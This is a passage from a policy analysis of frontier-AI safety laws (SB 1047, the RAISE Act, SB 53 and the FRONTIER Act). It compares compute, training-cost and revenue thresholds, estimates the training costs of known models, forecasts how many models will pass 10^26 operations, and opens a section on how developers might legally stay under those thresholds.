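| Model | 3 × 10^26 operations, $300 million | 1.2 × 10^26 operations, $90 million | Distilled model, $6 million |
| AI spending over three years | $2 billion | $600 million | Small |
| Revenue | $60 million over three years | $50 billion a year | Little |
| SB 1047 | Full duties | None | None |
| First RAISE Act | Full duties | None | None |
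| SB 53 | Basic duties | Heavier duties | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developer | Basic duties | None |

**Developer A** has the largest model and plenty of money, so both claims support heavy duties. SB 53 gets this wrong because its test counts only sales. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That is a quarter of A's average yearly revenue but less than 1% of its yearly AI spending. Spending is the better measure of the burden here, since A's investors have already supplied the money. The FRONTIER Act puts A in the right group, but only because A's revenue is just above $50 million.

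Developer B is exempt from SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act because it paid only 75 cents per 10^18 operations, while Developer A paid a dollar. At A's price, B's training run would have cost $120 million and both measures would have applied. Neither low danger nor inability to comply justifies the exemption, since B's model is over the compute threshold and B earns $5 million in less than an hour.

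SB 53 gives B the heavier duties. If B's model turns out to be harmless, those duties are unnecessary for safety, though B can easily afford them. The FRONTIER Act gives B only the basic duties because B has spent less than $1 billion on AI. That is a mistake if the aim is to assign the heavier duties to developers that can pay for them. It matters less for safety because every frontier developer's report on a new model must cover the model's abilities and risk assessments, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

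The two claims conflict over Developer C. If its model is about as capable as A's, leaving it out seriously misjudges the danger. But C could hardly afford the full duties, which would cost $5 million a year, nearly as much as it spent on the model. All four measures in effect put C's ability to comply ahead of the danger.

The first RAISE Act came closest to dealing with C, though it placed a duty on A and none on C. The New York State Senate's text required a large developer's safety protocol to describe how the developer would test whether somebody could use its model "to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. C's copy of A's model counts as a frontier model, but a copy of B's would not, because B's model cost too little.

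Asking A to guard against copying is probably the most practical way to reduce the danger from C without giving a small company duties it can't afford, but it doesn't help once C has made its copy.

Thresholds are likely to wrongly include more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with the number growing faster each year. Many of them will be well behind the leaders by then, and some may pose little danger. Each adds work for both the regulator and the developer. Better methods may also produce dangerous models below the threshold, so a law can cover models that pose little danger while missing dangerous ones. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* calls this outcome unfortunate but entirely plausible.

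### A threshold followed by tests

One way to reduce these mistakes is to use the threshold for fewer decisions. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call training computation a very imperfect guide to risk, but one that developers can measure and forecast early. They would use it only to pick out models for closer scrutiny and early precautions. Tests of what a model can do would largely determine whether its developer needs further safety measures. Direct estimates of the probability and severity of harm would be better still in theory, but Koessler and colleagues consider them too unreliable to determine those measures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also treats ability tests as a supplement to compute thresholds, and calls it misguided to debate which is better.

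Under such a law, A and B would both have to test their models. If A's model gave substantial help with making a pathogen and B's did not, A would have the heavier duties, and B would have little to do beyond testing. Neither company's revenue would affect its duties.

SB 53 already requires a version of this from large developers. Their safety frameworks must define the levels of model capability that could pose a catastrophic risk and explain how the developer checks for them. But each developer chooses its own levels, and A doesn't need a framework because its revenue is too low. SB 53 therefore uses revenue, a measure of ability to comply, to decide who has to look for danger.

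The main objection is that nobody has to test a model below the initial threshold. Tests can show that a model above the threshold is harmless, and its developer can then go back to lighter duties, but a dangerous model below it may be discovered only after somebody has used it to cause harm. This is a good reason to set the initial threshold low and to do without a $100 million floor.

Lowering the threshold tenfold might only about double the number of models to test. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 165 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, about twice as many as above 10^26. The lower threshold would still miss C, whose $6 million buys only about 4 × 10^24 operations under the H100 assumptions. A threshold low enough to include C would probably bring in many more models, most of them harmless, from companies and universities with little money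 for testing.

A company that runs its own ability tests has a reason to test less thoroughly. Koessler and colleagues warn of a similar problem with limits on estimated risk, which could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. A model may also pass a test and then become more capable when a user gives it better tools or more time to reason. Regulators would need outside testers and repeated tests, which add to the cost of compliance.

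The EU can regulate some models that fall below its threshold. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a scientific panel can alert regulators to such a model if it may pose systemic risk. Regulators can also consider how many people and businesses use a model, whatever it cost to train. These rules could cover a company like C, but only after somebody noticed its model. If C had published the weights by then, other people would already have copies.

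## How do the statutes calculate training cost?

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both price a training run as if the developer had rented its chips from a cloud company. A developer that owns its chips must therefore work out the market price of the same computing. The table compares the wording of SB 1047, from AGORA's copy, with that of the New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025) as passed.

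| Part of the formula | SB 1047 | First RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What to price | The "quantity of computing power" used to train the model | "compute used in the final training run" |
| Price | "average market prices of cloud compute" | "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" |
| Date | "at the start of training" | "at the start of training such model" |
| Who decides | "as reasonably assessed by the developer" | "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training" |

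The June 2024 wording of SB 1047 that Mowshowitz quoted had the developer assess the cost "at the time of training", which could mean any day of a run lasting months. Later that month, the version before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the price at the start of training. Some of the bill's duties began before training, so a developer needed a price it could look up on the first day.

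New York's definition begins with "the cost incurred to pay for compute", which sounds like money the developer actually spent. But the drafters almost certainly meant a hypothetical cost, because the definition then refers to market prices, which only makes sense if the cost is hypothetical.

### Which computing counts?

The RAISE Act excludes the cost of experiments that come before the final training run. SB 1047 has nearly the same effect indirectly, because it counts the computation used to train a particular model, and an experiment usually trains a different one.

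*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study from Stanford University and the research group Epoch AI, estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as its final run, with a median of 2.2. A developer whose final run cost just over the $100 million threshold may therefore have used about $220 million of computing at the same prices, including the part the threshold excludes.

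Training that comes after the main run is harder to classify. Cottier and colleagues treat fine-tuning as separate from the final training run, and a New York court that adopted their usage would have left it out of the cost. A court that read "final training run" very literally could instead count only the last stage. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the published training costs of MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model. Its three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips took about 258,000 GPU-hours and cost $0.53 million, but that stage followed further training on 7.5 trillion tokens, for which the table gives no price. Pricing the model at $0.53 million would be absurd, but the phrase doesn't strictly rule it out.

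SB 1047 is a little clearer because it defines fine-tuning as further training of a model the bill already covers, so further training of a model still below the threshold seems to count as ordinary training. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations and then another 2 × 10^25 on the same model would probably have had to add the two and calculate the cost of the total.

Neither text has a rule for computation that supports training but doesn't adjust the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts at a task. Those hours presumably count toward the training cost, since the run can't proceed without them. If a developer first has another model write millions of pages of training text, that work presumably doesn't count, even if it uses the same chips.

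Both formulas leave out salaries and the price of data. They include electricity, buildings and maintenance only to the extent that cloud companies recover those costs through rental prices.

### Which price?

Cloud companies sell the same chip at several prices. The hourly price is highest on demand and lower for customers who commit to renting for a year or more. Large customers negotiate further discounts. Cottier and colleagues asked providers for quotes and found that real prices could be well below the public ones. They used the three-year commitment price as the closest to what developers typically pay, even for shorter rentals.

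Suppose an H100 rents for $3 an hour on demand, $2 with a one-year commitment and $1.40 with a three-year commitment. These prices are invented, but the spread between them is not unusual. The run of 10^26 operations from the first section needs about 70.2 million GPU-hours, so it costs $211 million, $140 million or $98 million. Only the last figure is below the threshold. A simple average of the three prices gives $150 million. An average weighted by the hours customers buy at each price could be much higher or lower, but only the cloud companies know those hours.

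The New York State Senate added the word "published" in its first revision of the bill. This excludes private quotes, so outsiders may be able to repeat the calculation. It probably also raises the calculated cost, since published prices tend to be higher. But providers also publish their commitment prices, so the word doesn't determine which of the three figures to use.

The calculated cost also depends on the choice of chip. Cloud companies charge by the hour for a particular chip, whereas SB 1047 requires a price for a quantity of computation. If a newer chip does three times the work of an H100 for twice the hourly price, the same 10^26 operations would cost about $94 million. Under SB 1047, a developer that used H100s could argue for either this figure or the H100 figure. New York's text refers to the compute "used", which suggests that the cost should be based on the chip the developer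 ran.

Some chips have no real market. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and rents some types through its cloud but does not sell them. The "average market price" of a TPU is therefore Google's own rental price. A developer whose private chip nobody rents out would have to use the price of a similar chip.

Which country's prices to use is a smaller problem. New York's formula uses U.S. prices even for a training run in Norway. SB 1047 doesn't specify a country, so a developer could reasonably use either local prices or a world average.

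Long runs create trouble of their own:

- **A run that grows.** A developer plans 1.05 × 10^26 operations on H100s when they rent for $1.30 an hour, at a cost of about $96 million. Two months later it extends the run by a tenth, and the cost rises to $105 million. SB 1047 would now cover the model, but the deadline for its pre-training duties has passed.
- **A run that restarts.** A developer begins in January at $1.50 an hour, which makes a 10^26 run cost $105 million. It gives up and starts again in July, when the price is $1.40 and the same run costs $98 million. If the July run builds on weights saved in January, either month could be "the start of training".
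- **Work thrown away.** Developers sometimes return to an earlier saved copy of a model after something goes wrong, and repeat part of the run. Neither text specifies whether the discarded work counts.

SB 1047 would have had California's Government Operations Agency issue guidance on developers' safety duties, but did not direct it to explain how to calculate cost. The first RAISE Act did not assign that task to any agency either. The word "reasonably" would have protected a developer that made a defensible choice, but a court would have had to decide which choices were defensible. Two honest developers could calculate costs for identical training runs that differed by tens of millions of dollars.

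These gaps matter only when a run is near the threshold. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours, which cost $62 million at $2 an hour and more than $100 million at any price above $3.24. The choice of price would have made no legal difference, because on the earlier assumptions the run used about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, less than half the compute threshold.

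### One run, three costs

Cottier and colleagues compared three ways to price a training run: the cloud rental price, the cost of using chips that the developer owns, and the cost of the whole project, including staff. The results can be far apart, as the 10^26 run shows.

**Cloud price.** This is the $140 million from the first section, at $2 a GPU-hour.

**Owned chips.** A developer still has its chips after a run, so the cost of using them is the value they lose during it, plus electricity. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more work per dollar. Cottier and colleagues assumed a rate at which a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year, and approximated the loss during a run as follows:

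cost = value of one chip at the start × (GPU-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 + electricity

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the bracket converts GPU-hours into years of work by one chip. The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip loses value at the start of the run.

1. Suppose each H100 cost $40,000, including its share of the servers and network, and the run starts a year later. Each is then worth about $29,000.
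2. The run takes about 8,000 chip-years, so the chips lose about $75 million in value.
3. If each chip with its share of the cooling draws one kilowatt, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds $5.6 million. The total is just over $80 million.

The **whole-project** method adds the cost of experiments and staff. Multiplying $80 million by the median factor of 2.2 gives about $177 million for all the computing. In the four projects that Cottier and colleagues examined, staff made up 29% to 49% of the total cost, including employees' shares in the company. If staff make up 40% here, the project costs about $295 million. Their ranges give totals from about $135 million to $630 million.

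| Method | What it measures | Result for the 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud price | What a renter would pay for the final run | $140 million |
| Owned chips | What the final run costs an owner | Just over $80 million |
| Whole project | Computing, experiments and staff, with owned chips | About $295 million |

The statutes use the first method, cloud prices, so both would have covered an owner whose run actually cost about $80 million, if it used more than 10^26 operations. In Cottier and colleagues' study, which covered models through 2023, costs based on cloud prices were on average about twice those based on owned chips. They expected the cloud method to overstate what leading developers pay, since most own their chips or have private rental deals.

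Checks of the two methods against real training runs had mixed results. For BLOOM, a language model built by an international research project, the estimates were $1.99 million at cloud prices and $0.8 million on owned chips. The project reported spending $3 million, including experiments. The final run used about 37% of the project's energy, which suggests that it cost around $1.2 million, closer to the owned-chip estimate. For Meta's OPT-175B, the cost inferred from the developers' logbook is $1.98 million, much closer to the cloud estimate of $1.5 million than to the owned-chip estimate of $0.7 million. Both models are far smaller than the ones these laws target, so neither result is strong evidence of how accurate the methods would be for a $100 million run.

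Cottier and colleagues recommend the owned-chip method for leading models wherever there is enough information, because it better reflects what developers pay. That suits economists, but legislators have reasons to prefer cloud prices. The owned-chip method requires the date and price of every purchase, as well as a depreciation rate. Varying that rate within its plausible range changed the study's estimates by 10% to 15% on average. With cloud prices, two companies that do the same training run on the same chips should get the same cost, even if one got a large discount from Nvidia. If the threshold is meant to identify dangerous models, the discount shouldn't matter, because it doesn't make a model safer.

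The other purpose of a dollar threshold is to identify companies that can afford to comply. The method suits this purpose less well, because the rent a company would have paid isn't money it has.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

The most famous published training cost is for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the GPU hours for each training stage on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and assumes that each GPU rents for $2 an hour.

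| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2.664 million | $5.328 million |
| Training to handle longer texts | 0.119 million | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.005 million | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2.788 million | $5.576 million |

This calculation uses cloud prices, as SB 1047 and the RAISE Act do. DeepSeek trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 chips that it describes as its own, so the $5.576 million is an estimate of what renting them would have cost, not an amount the company paid. The chips would have cost about $82 million to buy at the $40,000 apiece assumed above.

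DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. The 5,000 GPU-hours counted for the last stage can hardly include training DeepSeek's R1 series of reasoning models, whose abilities the company distilled into V3 during that stage. If DeepSeek's experiments were in the range that Cottier and colleagues found elsewhere, the computing for the whole project would cost between $7 million and $22 million at the same rental price.

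*Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. The GPU-hours, at least, look about right for a model of this size. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict that training DeepSeek's model would take 2.9 × 10^24 operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, at a cost of about $2.9 million. The hours are within about 10% of DeepSeek's figure, but the cost is about half of DeepSeek's, mostly because the paper assumed a lower price for computing. We can't tell from a prediction like this how many experiments DeepSeek ran first.

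No realistic rental price would have brought DeepSeek-V3 near the $100 million threshold, because its chips would have had to rent for almost $36 an hour to reach it. The training run also used less than one-thirtieth of the compute needed to meet the compute threshold.

The formula's gaps could, however, easily decide whether a model meets the RAISE Act's $5 million threshold for distilled models. If a company had distilled a covered model using the same 2.788 million GPU-hours, the result would have been a frontier model under the act at $2 an hour, but not at any price below about $1.79. American cloud companies had little reason to offer the H800, so the developer would probably have needed to use the price of the H100 or some other substitute.

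### Fines as a share of training cost

SB 1047 also used the cloud price to calculate its maximum fines, which were 10% and 30% of a model's training cost. The attorney general could seek them only for violations that caused harm or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

Earlier versions limited penalties to the same percentages, but of the cost of developing the model, "excluding labor". That cost would presumably have included data and experiments. For a developer that rented all its chips, spent $140 million on the final run and used 2.2 times as much computation in total as that run took, the 10% limit would have been at least $31 million, compared with $14 million under the final text.

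Neither the bill's findings nor the Assembly committee's summary of the penalties explains why fines should depend on training cost. The most likely reason is that this makes fines larger for developers that spend more. A flat $1 million fine means little to a company that trains a $1 billion model, whereas 10% of the training cost is $100 million. Training cost was also convenient to use because the developer had already estimated nearly the same number to find out whether the bill applied. Replacing development cost with the market cost of compute meant the state would not have to argue with the company over which expenses belonged to which model.

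Training cost is still an odd measure of how bad a violation is, because if two developers caused the same harm through the same carelessness, the one with the more expensive model would face the larger fine. The bill made up for this by also letting the attorney general seek damages, so Mowshowitz described the total as a fine in proportion to training costs "plus damages for the actual harm".

The penalty clause prices computation "at the time of training", while the coverage test uses prices at the start. If the rental price fell steadily from $2 to $1.60 during the 10^26 run, the average would be $1.80 and the penalty base would drop from $140 million to about $126 million. Unlike the coverage test, the penalty clause also omits the developer's reasonable assessment, so a court could have reached its own figure. The New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025), as introduced, based its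 percentage fines on the figure the developer reported.

SB 1047's clause is unclear about fine-tuned models. Suppose a company spends $12 million fine-tuning a covered model that someone else trained for $300 million. If the fine-tuning was large enough, the result is itself a covered model. The computation "used to train the covered model" could mean the fine-tuning alone, which would limit the first fine to $1.2 million, or both stages, which would limit it to $31.2 million. The first reading seems fairer, since the fine-tuner had no part in the original run, but the clause doesn't require it.

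### Amounts "paid or incurred"

The FRONTIER Act avoids most of these problems because its threshold applies to what a company has spent on AI. Nobody has to find an average rental price or decide when a run began. The evidence is in invoices, payroll records and contracts. But the company has to decide which amounts count and which month each one belongs to.

A chip purchase apparently counts in full at once, so buying the hardware for a single run could take a company past the $1 billion spending threshold. The 30,000 chips in the first section's example would cost $1.2 billion at $40,000 each, but would lose only about $75 million in value during the run. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware cost $800 million to buy, but that using it for the final run cost $40 million, including electricity. The bill also has no deduction for chips that the company later sells.

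A company normally incurs a cost when it receives the goods or services, but it may pay earlier or later. If it pays $600 million in advance for three years of cloud computing, it incurs about $17 million of that each month. The US House of Representatives' text defines expenditures as amounts "paid or incurred", but bases the threshold on the expenditures a company "incurred" over 36 months. It's unclear whether the omission of "paid" from the threshold is deliberate. Presumably an amount shouldn't count both when the company incurs it and when it pays.

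It is also unclear whether training cost includes pay in company shares, which AI companies give researchers in large amounts without spending cash. Excluding shares reduced staff pay to between 19% and 33% of costs in Cottier and colleagues' four projects. American accounting rules generally treat share awards as an expense, which supports counting them, but the bill requires companies to disregard how their accounts treat an amount. A laboratory that spends $900 million in cash over three years and gives its researchers $200 million in shares is a large developer only if the shares count. The laboratory would also have to value the shares, which is difficult for a private company whose shares rarely trade.

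## Which models cost more than $100 million to train?

At cloud prices, the best estimates put the training cost of four publicly known models above $100 million: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Of these, only the two Grok models clearly used more than 10^26 operations in training. Several other models are too close to $100 million to tell whether they cost more or less than that, and the leading models of 2026 have no published cost estimates.

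### Where the estimates come from

Leading American developers do not publish the figure that SB 1047 or the first RAISE Act would have required them to work out, so most public numbers come from outsiders. Epoch AI keeps a list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, which had 33 entries in mid-2025. It estimates the operation count in one of three ways:

- **Size and data.** If the developer publishes the number of parameters and the amount of training text, the count is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, that is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25.
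- **Chips and time.** If the number of chips and the length of the run are known, the first section's formula gives the count.
- **Test scores.** Otherwise Epoch AI compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose computation it knows. When it tried this on models with known counts, the answer was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2 it was 4.6 times too high.

Epoch AI also supplied the costs in Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. The costs are based on cloud rental prices and adjusted for inflation. The method is close to the legal test because, as Cottier and colleagues explain, Epoch looks for a price from about two months before training began. However, it uses prices for three-year rental commitments, which may be below the market average.

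Epoch AI has also estimated training costs for the later models GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. It worked out ranges for GPT-4.5 while studying OpenAI's 2024 computing bill, and based its Grok 4 estimate on chip-hours. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

For models with no cost estimate, the table converts training operations to dollars at $1.40 per 10^18 operations, the rate from the H100 example in the first section. "Uncertain" means that a reasonable change in the price or the operation count would move the model across the $100 million line.

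| Model | Release | Operations | Cost and method | Source | Against $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $79 million, cloud price | Epoch AI; Stanford HAI | Uncertain |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | $192 million, cloud price | Epoch AI; Stanford HAI | Above |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $170 million, cloud price | Epoch AI; Stanford HAI | Uncertain |
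| Grok-2 (xAI) | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | $107 million, cloud price | Epoch AI; Stanford HAI | Uncertain |
| GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu, China) | August 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | About $50 million, converted from operations | Epoch AI | Uncertain |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, China) | December 2024 | About 3 × 10^24 | $5.6 million, cloud price | DeepSeek | Below |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | "A few tens of millions of dollars", method not stated | Anthropic, through Epoch AI | Below |
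| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 from test scores; 1.2 to 5.6 × 10^26 from chip-hours | $130 million to $1.2 billion, cloud price | Epoch AI; Epoch AI | Above |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | About $450 million, scaled from Grok 4 | Epoch AI | Above |
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei, China) | April 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | About $15 million, converted from operations | Epoch AI | Below |
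| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | $70 million to $280 million, converted from operations | Epoch AI | Uncertain |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | $490 million, cloud price | Epoch AI; Epoch AI | Above |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 2026 | No estimate | No estimate | None | Uncertain, probably above |

The range for GPT-4.5 comes from multiplying Epoch AI's low figures together and then its high ones. The low figures are 40,000 H100s for 90 days at $1.50 per chip-hour, which already comes to more than $100 million. The high figures are 100,000 chips for 165 days at $3 per chip-hour. All three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the true cost is probably well inside the range.

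### Models that change sides

Gemini Ultra cost more than $100 million to train at cloud prices, but less than that based on the cost of Google's own chips. Cottier and colleagues put the chip-based figure at $30 million, less than a sixth of the cloud figure. They estimate that each chip cost Google about $5,000, while an Nvidia A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020. The $30 million is uncertain by a factor of about five because Google's chips have no purchase price. SB 1047's formula would have counted only the cloud price.

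Using the chips for GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, and renting them would have cost $79 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indicated that training cost more than $100 million, according to Stanford HAI, but he may have been counting more than the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that using the chips for the whole project, including experiments, cost about $90 million, and staff would take the total well past $100 million. A 27% higher rental price would also put the rental figure above $100 million, without any change of method.

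Whether Llama 3.1 405B cost more than $100 million to train depends almost entirely on the hourly price assumed for an H100. Stanford HAI's estimate of $170 million works out to about $5.50 for each of the 30.84 million H100-hours in Meta's run. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September 2024, Epoch AI used $1.50 to $3 an hour for the same chip. At those prices, Llama would have cost $46 million to $93 million. The two runs were only months apart, so the gap may be due more to whose prices each estimate used than to timing.

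The same problem affects GLM-4-Plus, the largest Chinese model on Epoch AI's list. Its training cost is about $50 million at the H100 example's rate but about $160 million at the price per operation derived from Stanford HAI's figure for Llama. Its operation count is estimated from test scores, so the cost could be off by another factor of two or more.

### Why newer models are harder to place

Developers used to publish enough information for outsiders to estimate training costs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The 2025 edition had a section on training costs, but the contents of the 2026 edition's research chapter list no such section.

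Without those details, outsiders have to rely on test scores. These are a poor guide to how much computation went into training a reasoning model, because the model's scores also improve with the computation it uses to answer. Epoch AI therefore gives no operation count for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It lists both as probably above 10^25 operations, based on the models' abilities and their developers' resources.

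Reinforcement learning also makes the count less certain. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that this extra training took 1% to 30% as much computation as training the original model. If the original was GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the extra training would have cost about $0.5 million to $16 million at the H100 example's rate. Developers may now use a much larger share, but they rarely say how much.

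Using synthetic data, which other AI models produce, can move computation out of the training run. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition cites research in which mixing real and synthetic data made training five to ten times faster, though the finished models were no better. Since the legal formulas probably leave out the cost of producing the data, they would understate what such a model cost.

A company's total spending doesn't show what a single training run cost either. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. On the estimates above, GPT-4.5's final run accounted for 3% to 24% of that. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending presumably includes the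 cost of running its models for customers.

OpenAI's record shows that a new flagship model does not always cost more to train than the last. Earlier GPT models were each about a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 did not reach that scale, after the much larger GPT-4.5 had disappointed people inside and outside the industry.

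Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 very probably cost more than $100 million each to train. They led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities in November 2026, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold each year. On that trend, a run comparable to Grok 4's would have cost about $1.7 billion by July 2026. Published estimates for individual runs are much lower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's data through July 2026, measured by the cost of using owned chips, and finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4. Ten times GPT-4's $40 million is $400 million, about what Grok 4 cost.

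### Cost, computation and revenue compared

Some models cost more than $100 million to train but used fewer than 10^26 operations. Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million but used only half of 10^26 operations, so neither SB 1047 nor the first RAISE Act would have covered it. The same is true of Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-2 if Stanford HAI's cost estimates are right. GPT-4.5 also cost more than $100 million, but one of Epoch AI's two estimates of its operations is above 10^26 and the other is below. The estimate based on chip-hours is probably more reliable, because it does not depend on how well the model performed.

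No model trained with more than 10^26 operations is known to have cost less than $100 million, so the $100 million floor would not have exempted any model known to exceed the compute threshold.

By 2025, the $100 million threshold was close to exempting a model that exceeded the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Grok 4 cost an estimated 98 cents per 10^18 operations to train. At that price, a model just over the compute threshold would have cost about $98 million and been exempt. Claude Opus 4 could be such a model, since Epoch AI estimates that its training used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations.

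Revenue gives a different picture again, because it belongs to the company.

| Company | Training run over $100 million | Model above 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Yes (Grok 3, Grok 4) | Yes (Grok 3, Grok 4) | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes (GPT-4.5) | Probably (GPT-4.5) | Yes |
| Google | Yes (Gemini Ultra) | No public estimate | Yes |
| Anthropic | Uncertain (Claude Opus 4) | Uncertain (Claude Opus 4) | Yes |
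| Meta | Uncertain (Llama 3.1 405B) | None known by mid-2025 | Yes |
| Huawei | None known | None known | Yes |
| DeepSeek | None known | None known | Not public |

Every company known or thought likely to have passed 10^26 operations also has far more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI, for example, took in about $3.7 billion in 2024. So SB 53's revenue test does not yet seem to have exempted any known developer from the heavier duties. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could in theory pass 10^26 operations and still avoid those duties, but there is no confirmed public example. Such a laboratory might well keep its largest model private, though, and then no database would list it.

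Chinese developers may provide the first real cases. According to Stanford HAI, the training computation of China's ten most compute-intensive language models has grown about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold elsewhere. If the largest Chinese models kept that pace after GLM-4-Plus, one would have passed 10^26 operations around mid-2025, although no public estimate confirms this.

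Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Alibaba would still easily exceed the $500 million revenue threshold from its online shops alone, but an independent laboratory might not.

### How many models will pass 10^26?

Lawyers' guides to the state acts often include a forecast of how many models will exceed a compute threshold. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring wrote in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that "only a handful" of models exceeded 10^26 operations, but that unnamed analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. These numbers match those in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published on 30 May 2025.

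The study first projects the largest training run of each year from investment in chips, their performance per dollar, and the length of the run. It then assumes the year's other models are distributed below the largest one in roughly the pattern seen since 2010, and keeps a running total of the models above the threshold.

| By the start of | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
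| 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median case assumes that somebody builds a $200 billion training cluster by 2030. In the conservative case, disappointing progress stops investment from growing once the clusters already under construction are finished.

The median case also has 80 models by the start of 2028. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts a median of 81 models about a year later. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's data on notable models, so they are not independent. The second forecast is also less certain than its median suggests. For the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it gives a range of 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028.

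The count based on public estimates is so far below the study's median projection of 10 models by the start of 2026. Grok 3 and Grok 4 clearly cost more than $100 million to train, according to those estimates, and GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 may have as well. Nothing published since the start of 2026 brings the count close to the 30 projected for January 2027.

Secrecy probably explains much of the gap. A model is counted only if somebody can estimate its training computation, and the largest developers have stopped publishing the information needed to do so. Epoch AI puts recent leading models in general at around 10^26 operations, so many uncounted models could be just above or just below the threshold.

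But part of the gap may be real. The study assumed that the yearly number of notable models with known computation would grow by 18%, but Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, fewer than the year before. OpenAI's turn away from ever larger models would also reduce the number that cost more than $100 million. The conservative figure of about 10 by January 2027 fits the public evidence better than the median, though the true number could easily be 30.

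State regulators may see more models than the study counts. Epoch AI counts each new training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and the R1 reasoning model built from it count as one model, but SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new report whenever it substantially modifies a frontier model. The study also leaves out models that aren't notable, which matters more as a threshold falls behind the frontier. In 2025 at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 operations, and fewer than half of them were notable. The study projects that by 2030, 10^26 operations will be about average for a notable model.

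The number of companies under these laws will probably grow more slowly than the number of models, because a few companies release many of them. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025. A company needs only one safety framework, however many models it trains.

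## How could a developer avoid the line, and who could check?

A developer can stay under a $100 million threshold by training a cheaper model, or by arranging an expensive run so that part of its cost doesn't count. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call such arrangements "avoision" if they comply with the letter of a law, work against its purpose and leave the company better off. One of their examples is Chrysler, which designed a 2001 car so that it counted as a light truck and faced looser environmental rules.

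The table compares five ways to stay under a threshold. The cost column refers to the $100 million tests in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act.

| Arrangement | Cost test | Compute test | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|
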